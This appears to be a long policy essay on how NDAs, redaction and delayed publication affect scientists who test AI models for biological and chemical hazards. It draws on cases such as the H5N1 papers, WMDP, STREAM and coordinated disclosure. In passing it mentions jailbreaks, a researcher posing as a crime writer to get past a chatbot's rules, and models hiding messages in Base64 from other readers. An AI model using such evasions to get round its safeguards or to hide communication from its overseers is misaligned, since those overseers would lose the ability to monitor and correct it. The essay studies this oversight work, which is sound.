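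METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face hack, includes a similar statement. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators also acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Contract terms would not remove this pressure, and an academic hoping for a second contract would presumably feel it too.

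The best evidence of Anthropic's terms is what assessors have published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated one in May 2026. For another review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic evidently lets at least one assessor criticise it in print, but a biologist whose assessment produces dangerous answers might get different terms.

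Google's part in the *Frontier Risk Report* is similarly encouraging, but that project wasn't a biology test, and its terms may be a poor guide to what Google DeepMind asks of a virologist.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, so a scientist on secondment there would presumably need official permission to publish. UK AISI directs readers to its Canadian counterpart's case for "selective disclosure", which means explaining an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that readers need to know why an evaluation exists and which risks it tests to judge its design. Selective disclosure would leave an academic with a good deal to write about, but it is advice to evaluators and gives nobody a contractual right to publish.

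Some assessors can't say which developers they work for. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, surveyed developers about external testing, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and others, but another company preferred not to identify the organisations it used. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has supplied an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR (2026) warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information.

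METR rehearses awkward questions with new employees, but few virologists will have had this training when a hiring committee asks what they did last summer or a journalist asks whether chatbots are becoming dangerous. An honest answer may draw on confidential information, and refusing to answer may also reveal something.

### Why some universities refuse a veto

Many research universities let a sponsor read a draft but not block its publication. They commonly allow one to three months for the review, during which the sponsor can point out its confidential information or apply for a patent.

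A developer's veto over publication can make the published results misleading. Suppose five university teams test a model, and two of them find a serious hazard. If the developer lets only the other three publish, the published papers may all be accurate, but together they will make the model look safe.

Universities also have legal reasons to keep research publishable. American export rules generally exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers are free to publish it. A short review to protect a sponsor's proprietary information doesn't usually endanger the exemption, but a veto over publication can. Without the exemption, the university might need a government licence before some foreign students could work with controlled technology. In Britain, where most universities are charities, research normally has to reach the public to count as charitable.

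A veto is especially risky for doctoral students. Examiners have to read the thesis, and the university normally makes it available afterwards. The university can often delay public access for a fixed period, but it can't sensibly award a doctorate for a chapter that the examiners aren't allowed to see. A student whose main result is under an indefinite NDA may have to start another project.

University rules of this kind mostly govern contracts that the university signs. Many American universities also let professors consult privately for about a day a week. A professor who does this usually signs a personal contract, which the university may never see. This suits a developer two weeks from a launch, because negotiating with a university can take months. But the professor gets no help from the university's contracts office, and students generally can't take part. A supervisor might also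 realise that a student is about to spend six months repeating a confidential test, and be unable to say so.

### One finding under two contracts

Suppose a developer hires a postdoc to test a new model with 40 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. The model answers 26 correctly (65%), and its predecessor answered 12 (30%). One of the new answers contains a practical tip that would help someone grow a dangerous virus. The postdoc tells the developer about it and finishes a draft paper on 1 March. The developer launches the model on 1 April.

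The table compares a total NDA that has no end date with a contract that gives the company 60 days to review the draft and remove only hazardous detail.

| | Total NDA | 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| The two scores | Secret | Published |
| The dangerous answer and its prompt | Secret | Secret |
| The general method | Secret | Published |
| The developer's name | Secret | Published |
| Earliest publication | Never, without permission | 30 April |
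| On a job application | At most, a consultancy | A paper or preprint |

Both contracts prohibit publishing the dangerous answer, so the total NDA gives the public no extra protection from it. The total NDA does protect the company from an unflattering comparison, and it prevents the postdoc from publishing the paper.

Under the 60-day contract, the company might still call the rise from 30% to 65% an attention hazard, because attackers could learn from it which model to use, but the company would also have a commercial motive for saying so. If the company alone decides what counts as hazardous detail, its limited right is close to a veto. The review could also end too early. If the postdoc had finished on 1 January, it would have ended on 2 March, and the paper could have described a product that the company had not yet announced. A sensible contract would let the company delay publication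 until the launch, but no longer.

### Developers' reasons for broad terms

Developers have reasons for asking for more than this. An outside assessor may see a model without safeguards, its raw reasoning and the company's internal test results, all of which would interest a competitor. METR is bound by these restrictions and still considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. Assessors can also leak information by accident. METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive information in the name of a calendar event, which then appears on the display outside a meeting room.

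Developers also make everything confidential at the start as a precaution, because nobody can tell before a test which answers will be dangerous. One broad clause also saves them from sorting thousands of transcripts. Finally, a developer that dislikes an academic's conditions can usually hire someone who will accept its own. If academics insist on too much, developers may learn less about their models, and the academics may still have nothing to publish.

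Still, a single permanent non-disclosure clause covering the whole study is much broader than these reasons justify. Competitors lose interest in most facts about a model once it is public and a better one has replaced it. Dangerous biological information stays sensitive for longer, but it is often a small part of the study.

### Narrower clauses and outside arbitration

The obvious remedy is to give each kind of secret its own clause and end date. Details of an unreleased product could become publishable at launch, and a jailbreak prompt could become publishable once the flaw is fixed or after a set period. Hazardous biological detail could stay confidential under a written definition. Everything else would be publishable 60 days after the company received the draft. Silence would count as consent, because under a clause like OpenAI's that requires written approval, a company can block a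 paper by not answering an email.

Expiry dates on non-disclosure terms help only if they come soon enough, and a broad reading of "trade secret" could remove the time limit. A contract could prevent this by stating that an assessor's scores are not trade secrets once the model is public.

A third party could rule on disputes between the company and the scientist about hazardous detail. The advisory board for the trial by Hong and colleagues is a partial precedent. A standing panel might do this for contracts, with perhaps two weeks to decide on each disputed passage. Its members would need to see the dangerous material and sign NDAs themselves, and they might disagree as widely as the reviewers of Twist Bioscience's report did. The company would also have to accept the panel's rulings as binding. Otherwise it would keep its veto, although it might be embarrassed to use it.

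Standard contracts would help academics who can't negotiate much alone. Brundage and colleagues propose standardized terms for audits of AI companies, mainly so that the companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Under these terms, a company could correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence its conclusions. The most sensitive information might go to a few auditors on the company's premises under an especially strict NDA. The public would get a summarized or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

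These proposals are meant to make audits trustworthy, and they would solve only part of an academic's problem. A full report to a company's board might lead to important changes, but it would not count as a publication. The public version would be more useful to the academic, at least if it named the scientists who did the work.

### Testing without a contract

Scientists who test public models on their own aren't bound by an NDA, but they also have no contract permitting the work. Checking whether a chatbot will help make a weapon can look like trying to make one, and it may break the terms of use that every customer accepts. The company could close the tester's account or, in principle, sue.

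*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise, at a minimum, not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). The possibility of a lawsuit can be enough to stop research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. Studying a social network is different from testing a chatbot for biological hazards, but a virologist without money for lawyers might well react the same way.

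A malicious user can claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers and auditors only if they followed established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody would be answerable for harm. Strict conditions would make a safe harbour easier for developers to accept but might exclude some of the independent testers who need it most.

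Existing policies somewhat encourage people to report security flaws. Anthropic has a responsible disclosure policy with a reporting form. OpenAI welcomes good-faith vulnerability research but requires people who report a security incident to share the information "unconditionally". This presumably means they can't make a report depend on permission to publish. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers are still at risk because policies are uncertain and inconsistent.

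If Esvelt broke a chatbot's rules by posing as a crime writer, a safe harbour might have kept him from losing his account. It would not have made his transcripts any safer to publish or given an independent tester access to an unreleased model like the one Relman saw.

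## Withheld results and redacted reports

Even when a finding is dangerous or a contract is strict, some of a scientist's work may still be published. It may appear as a complete paper two years late, a paper with some material withheld, or a line in a company's report. Some of these forms are far more useful to other researchers than others, and not all of them name the scientist.

### Five outcomes

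The table compares five outcomes. "Gated" data are available only to readers whom somebody has approved.

| Outcome | Readers can check | They can cite | They can build on | Name on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing appears | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody's |
| The developer reports a summary | Whether it fits the rest of the report | The developer's report | The broad conclusion | The developer's, perhaps with thanks to the tester |
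| Publication is delayed | Nothing at first, then everything | The paper, once it is out | Everything that is still current | The scientists' |
| A paper appears with parts removed | The reasoning and the remaining data | The paper | The general result, but perhaps not the method | The scientists' |
| A paper appears with gated data | The reasoning; the data too, if approved | The paper | The method; the data too, if approved | The scientists' |

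Nobody knows how often results are withheld. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), no one collects figures across journals on how many papers editors reject or change because of security concerns. Between 2005 and 2012, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed only six manuscripts. Some people take this as a sign that dangerous papers are rare, while others suspect that they are going unnoticed. Withheld results are probably even harder to count in AI hazard assessment, because a finding under an NDA may never reach a journal. Two teams could also spend months on the same test without knowing it.

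Later researchers can at least cite a developer's summary, but the citation credits the company rather than the virologist whose finding the summary reports.

Delaying a paper can be fairly harmless. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. It had already sent the proofs to reporters when a senior health official wrote to object. The journal postponed the article while its publisher, the National Academy of Sciences, met government representatives. The Academy's council then published the article as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president, so the authors lost only some time. A long delay would do more damage to a test of an AI model, since most people would be using a different model by the time the paper came out.

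Redaction and gating can look the same to an ordinary reader, but gating gives qualified readers some way to get the missing material. The best-known attempt to publish dangerous biology with parts removed had no such way for them to get it.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams found genetic changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

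In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that both teams publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement in which board members explained their unanimous recommendation and called it unprecedented in the life sciences. One signatory, the microbiologist David Relman, later tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement.

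The advice was not binding. In 2005 *Science* had published a paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus without the text changes the board suggested. This time the government endorsed the advice and passed it on to the authors and editors.

The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as officials watching for the same mutations in wild birds. The government said it was working on a secure way to share them. The editors of both journals put off their decisions until they knew how it would work, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised the government would need such a system, but nobody had built one.

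Nobody built a system for sharing withheld details with selected recipients in time for these papers either. In March 2012 the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still called the need critical and noted that many of the unanswered questions were legal. Export control was probably among them, since secret research can lose its usual exemption from American export rules, and sending the details to selected laboratories abroad might then have required licences. Lewis and colleagues mention that the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's work.

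Somebody would also have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories had a legitimate need for the details, and the secret would have become harder to keep as the list grew. If each of 100 laboratories independently had a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A list of five laboratories would be much safer but would leave out most of the people watching for the virus.

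The realistic choice was to publish the details for everyone or keep them from nearly everyone. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended full publication after a delay, and *Science* decided to wait, as Jef Akst reported in *Bird Flu Paper Publication Delayed*. Both teams revised their papers and added clarifications. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, with new data and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

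The disagreement was partly about what the experiments had shown. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's mutations did appear to produce one, and that his paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic. The minority agreed that cooperation was important but doubted that the data would soon be of much use to existing surveillance.

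The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to Akst. After a delay of some months, both teams published complete papers under their own names, Kawaoka's in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. Since the December redactions never took place, the episode shows little about how scientists fare with a redacted paper. It does suggest that promising access to selected readers is of little use until someone has set up a system to provide it.

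### The botulinum toxin "type H" sequence

In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new botulinum toxin, which became known as type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most dangerous toxins to humans, and the team believed that no existing antitoxin worked against this one. The team voluntarily withheld the toxin's genetic sequence from public databases when it published in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, which allowed the omission because no antitoxin was available.

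The researchers published two papers under their own names, which anyone could cite. But the toxin's sequence was withheld, so outside specialists couldn't compare it with those of the seven known types, which was the obvious way to check whether the toxin was new.

Other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium and tested them. They reported in 2016 that the toxin was a hybrid, similar in structure to two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The reason for secrecy had therefore been mistaken. If the sequence had been public, somebody would probably have noticed the resemblance much sooner.

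The case also raises a question about motives, though this team's may have been sound. Researchers who withhold a sequence largely avoid competition on the subject. Paul Keim, who had signed the NSABB's explanation of its bird flu advice, wrote a commentary on the later findings. Lewis and colleagues quote him as arguing that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons when public health is at stake. An outsider would find it hard to tell such reasons from caution, because the sequence is withheld either way.

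### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A Swiss government laboratory had invited Ekins's company to speak at a conference on how new technologies might be misused. To prepare, the team set its drug-discovery model to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the model generated about 40,000, including a known nerve agent.

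The authors described what they had done but left out the list of molecules and the details needed to repeat the work exactly. The article still attracted a great deal of attention, and it was apparently the one that later brought Ekins the unwelcome enquiries about chemical weapons.

Readers can't do much to check the figure of 40,000. The molecules were predicted but never made, so the figure is not a count of working poisons. Without the list, an outside chemist can't tell how many were new, how many anyone could produce, or how many the model wrongly scored as toxic.

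The general claim is easier to test, because a specialist could try something similar with other software and data. A specialist with bad intentions could do the same, so the redaction mainly protects against people who lack those skills but might be able to use a finished list.

### Coordinated disclosure

The biologists and chemists in these cases had to work out what to do almost from scratch. Computer security has a routine for dangerous findings, and it normally ends in a paper. In the early days of consumer computing, people often posted flaws to mailing lists. Hall and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, in which the finder immediately tells the public everything, from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected party first and publishes after a delay. A typical case of coordinated disclosure goes like this:

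1. The researcher confirms the flaw and keeps a dated record of the evidence.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the product's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it and a proposed publication date.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and finds out which products have it.
4. The maker prepares a repair. The two sides discuss the date, sometimes with help from a neutral coordinator if several companies use the same component.
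5. The maker releases the repair and often credits the researcher in its security notice.
6. The researcher publishes the finding.

Security researchers widely consider it good practice to report a flaw privately and eventually publish it, since users have an interest in knowing about it. Hall and colleagues add that a good attack paper should offer more than the attack, such as a suggested fix or a lesson for designers.

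The deadline protects the researcher as well as the public. A researcher who reports a flaw on 1 March with a 90-day deadline can plan to publish on 30 May, even if the maker never replies. Without a deadline, the maker could keep asking for another month and would have little reason to stop, because the delay mostly hurts the researcher. The dated report is also evidence that the researcher was first if another team finds the same flaw in April, and that they gave fair warning if the maker threatens to sue.

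Giving a manufacturer fair warning does not guarantee publication, however. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip system that lets a car recognise its key. Without the right signal from the key, an immobiliser keeps the engine from starting. The three warned the chip's manufacturer about nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference, in August 2013.

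Volkswagen, whose cars used the chip, and the defence company Thales went to the High Court in London. The researchers had worked out the secret algorithm from software sold online, and the companies argued that publishing it would misuse confidential information. The companies would have accepted a version without the algorithm, but the researchers refused, presumably because other specialists would have struggled to check the analysis without it. In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

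The paper appeared in August 2015, after a settlement, with one sentence removed. The researchers kept their names on it, but the dispute had delayed publication by two years and presumably cost their universities a good deal in legal fees. The company that sued them was not the one they had warned. The same problem could arise when several AI developers' models share a weakness, because a developer that the tester never contacted hasn't agreed to any disclosure deadline.

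### Hazards that nobody can patch

The immobiliser was harder to repair than ordinary software because a carmaker can't send a new chip over the internet, which made it a little like a biological hazard. But owners could still buy a steering lock, and the weakness was in the cars whether or not anyone wrote about it. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that a vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has found.

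The argument is weaker when scientists make the dangerous thing themselves. Critics of the H5N1 experiments thought that Fouchier and Kawaoka were creating a risk rather than dealing with an existing one. One reply is that the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, although not all in the same strain, and might have combined there without a terrorist's help. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors", in which case keeping the mutations secret would have hindered the people watching for a natural pandemic.

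Coordinated disclosure therefore seems to apply only in part. If no repair is possible, publishing a dangerous protocol just because 90 days have passed would be reckless. An agreed date for publishing the rest of the study is still useful, as in the 60-day contract described earlier.

The dangerous passage could have a review date rather than a release date. Each year, a panel might ask whether a treatment now exists, whether companies that make DNA can screen for it, and whether the original fear was justified. With such a review, the type H sequence might have been released earlier. The scientist would also not have to reopen the matter alone, which is awkward after calling their own finding too dangerous to share.

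### What two AI benchmarks published

Benchmark authors have to make these decisions for hundreds or thousands of questions at a time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published most of the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions are a proxy because they avoid the most dangerous knowledge and ask about things close to it, such as an earlier step or a single component. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well might still be unable to combine the steps and components.

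Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the team immediately removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers considered whether publication would comply with export rules. The resulting paper has more than 50 named authors, including Kevin Esvelt, and anyone can download the questions.

The team kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test of "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a model. Unlearning reduced one model's score on the public biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the private and public questions were similar both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the secret ones, at least for the two models in the experiment. This was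 a sensible use of withheld material, though readers cannot check the private scores.

The Virology Capabilities Test came out a year later and withholds more, though it too leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). SecureBio published a paper in 2025 with the authors' names, the method, the results and sample questions. It shares the full set of questions with AI developers but doesn't put it online. A virologist who contributed to the test can therefore point to a paper, but most colleagues can't read the full set.

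Both benchmarks have shrunk. The virology test began with 322 questions, while the Beam report puts the full set at 279 and uses only the 107 that don't require an image. Readers can't tell from these totals which questions were removed, or whether they were the hard ones. WMDP went from 4,157 questions in the Center for AI Safety's early announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, to the present 3,668, but its questions are public, so anyone with both versions can compare them line by line.

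Private questions also make it harder to notice when a developer has changed the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a format of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

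OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so there is no reason to suspect concealment. The easier format may not have been hard enough to separate the two models. Still, a reader who had only OpenAI's report would have drawn the wrong conclusion about o3, and no dangerous information was involved.

### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups: how a test relates to a real threat, how it was built and scored, how testers elicited answers from the model, how the model performed, how people performed, and what the developer concluded. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities,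 civil society and AI companies, partly to avoid asking developers to disclose anything hazardous.

STREAM requires at least one sample question and answer for each test, but the developer may black out large parts of them. McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example that asks for a way to modify a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and the steps hidden. Readers can still distinguish a demanding test of planning from a quiz about facts, because the example shows the kind of task, the length of the hidden steps (about 600 words) and the question's difficulty (54th percentile).

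When a detail is too sensitive even for this, the developer can show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The developer then loses no points for leaving the detail out.

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write STREAM, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so a low score did not mean that a developer had broken a promise. None of the reports gave a sample question for any of its tests. The Claude report described a test with 33 private questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether answering them required recalling facts or planning a series of steps.

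Disclosing that the test had 33 questions helps readers interpret the scores without giving attackers useful information. Suppose a model answered 20 correctly, or 61%. If we treat the questions as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 75%. A reader would therefore know not to read much into a ten-point difference between two models.

STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, with some preliminary guidance on uplift studies and none on red teaming. Red-teaming transcripts are often the most hazardous material an academic produces for a developer, so the standard doesn't yet help with some of the hardest decisions.

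### Redaction and weak methods

Removing the method from a report also removes the evidence of the method's faults, so a claim of hazard could rest on a test that was too small, too easy or badly marked without readers knowing. McCaslin and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of this, but they cite other industries that presented misleading evidence of safety. Their examples include tobacco companies, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, and Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

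Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem than fraud. The type H researchers seem to have believed what they wrote, but the missing sequence made their error as hard to detect as a lie would have been.

The objection is strongest when information was removed without good reason. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the others, though the virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken the harder format. Human scores, question counts and marking rules rarely help an attacker, and leaving them in would answer much of the objection without any secret review.

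The usual reply is that qualified people can check the part that really is hazardous in confidence. The type H case partly supports this, because laboratories that obtained the strains found the error. But they found it by repeating the tests, and reviewers who only read the manuscript might well have missed it.

The equivalent for an AI test would be giving a reviewer the questions, the marking scheme, the model's raw answers and access to the same version of the model. The reviewer doesn't need to check everything. If 10% of the answers have the wrong mark, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 33%, although errors that rare would not usually change the conclusion. A biologist could mark 20 answers again in a day or two, which is realistic even shortly before a launch.

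The review's usefulness depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say afterwards. A reviewer could truthfully say "we have seen the omitted details" even if those details were terrible. A useful statement would describe what the reviewer checked and any disagreement with the developer, and the reviewer would need the right to publish it even when it was unwelcome. Who chooses the reviewer also matters, because a developer could look for a lenient one, just as it could with an auditor.

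Even a good confidential review involves only a few people, whereas a specialist nobody would have thought to invite can notice something odd in a public dataset years later. A reviewer's approval also doesn't help other scientists reuse a question or improve a protocol they can't see.

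## Publication records and promotion

Universities promote scientists largely on what other scientists think of their work, and those scientists can't judge work they can't see. Nobody seems to have measured how many jobs or promotions people have lost by doing AI hazard assessment. The nearest evidence, from military colleges, weapons laboratories and an intelligence agency, is only an analogy. Those institutions employ the people who do their secret work and can reward them for it, whereas an AI developer usually hires an academic for a few weeks and leaves the rewards to the university.

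### How a result earns credit

A result normally earns credit in four steps. Publication establishes priority, meaning who had the result first. Reviewers certify that it looks sound. Other researchers cite it, which shows they found a use for it. Years later, when the scientist comes up for promotion, outside experts write letters comparing them with others at the same career stage.

Suppose a virologist discovers that an unreleased chatbot can diagnose failed cell cultures from photographs. Under a total NDA, the virologist can't publish the finding or describe it to a promotion committee. The developer's logs would record who found it and when, but the virologist can't use them without the developer's help. The developer's staff may have checked the finding more carefully than a journal would have, but the committee has no way of knowing that.

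Priority is the easiest step to repair. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution two years later. A scientist today could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, and release the document when it was safe. Anyone could confirm that the document existed when the hash was published. But a hash doesn't show whether the finding is right or important, so it doesn't help with the other three steps.

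A delay postpones all four steps but does not prevent them. The Megamos car-key paper still came out after two years. The risk is that another team publishes first or that the promotion committee meets before the paper appears.

Redaction mostly makes a paper harder to review. Urbina and colleagues could still claim priority for their article on toxic molecules, and other researchers could cite it, but nobody could check the withheld list of molecules. A journal might show its reviewers the full version of a redacted paper, but the experts who write promotion letters would probably see only the public one.

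A finding can be very useful and still earn no citations. According to Ahmad and colleagues, people who tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards, and OpenAI used their prompts as seeds for automated tests, having GPT-4 write many more like them. A prompt in a company's test set earns no citations, however many models the company runs it on. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read. If the testers had published, the follow-up work would have cited them.

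Letter writers who cannot read the candidate's work can vouch only for the candidate's general reputation. The person best able to judge the work may be another tester of the same model, who has also signed an NDA.

### Two invented careers

The cost depends heavily on career stage, as a simple calculation shows. All the numbers in it are invented.

An assistant professor expects to publish 12 papers in the six years before a tenure decision, or two a year. If the professor spends 20% of their research time on confidential testing for two of those years, the expected loss is 0.8 of a paper (0.2 × 2 years × 2 papers a year), or about 7% of the total.

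A postdoc expects to write three papers during a two-year contract but spends half of that time on hazard testing that cannot be published. The expected loss is 0.5 × 2 years × 1.5 papers a year, or 1.5 papers, which leaves the postdoc with half as many papers from the contract to show the next employer.

The calculation assumes that papers are proportional to time, that all papers count equally, and that the testing neither produces papers nor helps with the scientist's other research. None of these assumptions is quite true. A professor's papers often come mainly from students and postdocs, who keep working while the professor tests chatbots, so the professor may lose less than 0.8 papers. The postdoc may lose more than 1.5, because a committee gives little credit for half a paper. But if the contract allowed the postdoc to publish one paper on the testing, the loss would fall to 0.5.

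The difference between the professor and the postdoc is just as striking if a single outstanding paper decides a career. Suppose that each paper has a 20% chance of persuading a committee, and that the number of papers follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The chance of having at least one such paper is then 1 − e^(−0.2m), which falls from 91% to 89% for the professor and from 45% to 26% for the postdoc.

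Even this leaves out the worst case, in which the secret finding would have been the outstanding paper. A professor who has lost 0.8 of an average paper may have lost their best result of the six years. This is probably rare, since most chatbot tests don't produce anything remarkable, but a scientist can't tell beforehand whether theirs will.

### What counts in biology, chemistry and computer security

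The same restriction also costs more in some fields than in others. The table gives rough customs, and individual departments differ.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Journal papers, often with a preprint | Journal papers, sometimes patents | Papers at a few selective conferences |
| Time from submission to publication | Several months to more than a year | Often a few months | Several months, with fixed deadlines |
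| Reports of flaws | Seldom count | Seldom count | Help a reputation, and often lead to a paper |
| Datasets | Some credit, mostly through an accompanying paper | Some credit, mostly through an accompanying paper | Some credit; conferences often assess code and data alongside the paper |

Acknowledgements count for very little in all three fields.

Security researchers probably lose the least. A flaw in ordinary software usually gets a public reference number, and the maker's notice often names the finder, so a researcher can list the finding on a CV even before writing a paper. A jailbreak reported under one of OpenAI's biology bounties gets no comparable public record, because the NDA covers the finding. Short delays also hurt security researchers more than the table might suggest, because if an NDA expires a week after a conference deadline, the paper may have to wait months for the next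 one.

Chemists cannot use patents in place of papers for results that have to stay secret, because patent offices publish the applications.

Biologists are used to careful rules about who did what, and these rules can work against them here. *A field guide to cultivating computational biology* (Way, Greene and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists whose main work is analysing data or writing software are often middle authors on other people's papers. Evaluators may regard middle authorship as worthless or even as a bad sign, and they often discount shared first authorship too. One reviewer asked a computational biologist, "How do people like you ever get last-author papers?"

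Way and colleagues collected such remarks on Twitter, presumably mostly from people with a grievance, so the remarks don't show how common the problem is. But they do show that it arises when a reviewer from a neighbouring field doesn't know what the contribution involved. A virology department considering someone who writes test questions for chatbots could easily make the same mistake.

Two of their other observations apply even to hazard work that a scientist is free to publish. Researchers often mention a dataset or program by name without citing the paper about it, so citation counts understate its use. And applying standard methods does little for a scientist's record, however unusual the data. A biologist who runs the same virology test on every new model may be doing something valuable, but after the first paper a committee will probably consider it routine.

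### Authorship and early access

Some hazard assessment work helps a researcher's publication record. Benchmark papers often name the people who wrote the questions as authors. *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, lists more than 50 authors. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of difficult academic questions, offered co-authorship to people whose questions they accepted, and many hundreds took it up.

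A virologist who spends 30 hours writing ten questions for an AI hazard test might become a coauthor of a paper that other researchers cite hundreds of times, whereas a laboratory study might take 3,000 hours. But a promotion committee will want to know what the virologist did, and it can't learn that from the fortieth name in a list of fifty. If the questions are private, an outside expert can't read them to find out either. A short public statement of who wrote and checked which parts of the test would help, and it needn't reveal any questions.

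Testers may also benefit from early access, which Ahmad and colleagues consider potentially unfair to other researchers, though they don't report how often it helps testers or by how much.

The head start from early access to a model probably matters little to most biologists. Four weeks gives a tester only a slight lead on a year-long laboratory study. A security researcher might gain much more, since four weeks could be enough to make this year's conference deadline instead of next year's. Testers may also benefit in ways unrelated to the head start. A chemist who learns that a model is good at planning syntheses may use it in their own laboratory for years, and a tester who impresses a company may later get a grant from it.

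Ahmad and colleagues warn that early snapshots of a model aren't always representative of the version the public gets, and that changes to the model can make findings about the snapshots obsolete. A researcher who built a study around a weakness in a snapshot could find at launch that the weakness was gone.

A company could bar testers from applying what they learn to their own research until the model is public. That would be fairer to the researchers who compete with them, but it would also remove one of the few career benefits of a confidential contract.

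### Promotion rules where research is secret

American military colleges have had to decide how to judge professors whose best work may be secret. The Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Institute of Technology grant graduate degrees in technical subjects and do restricted research, but most of what they have published about promotion covers procedure.

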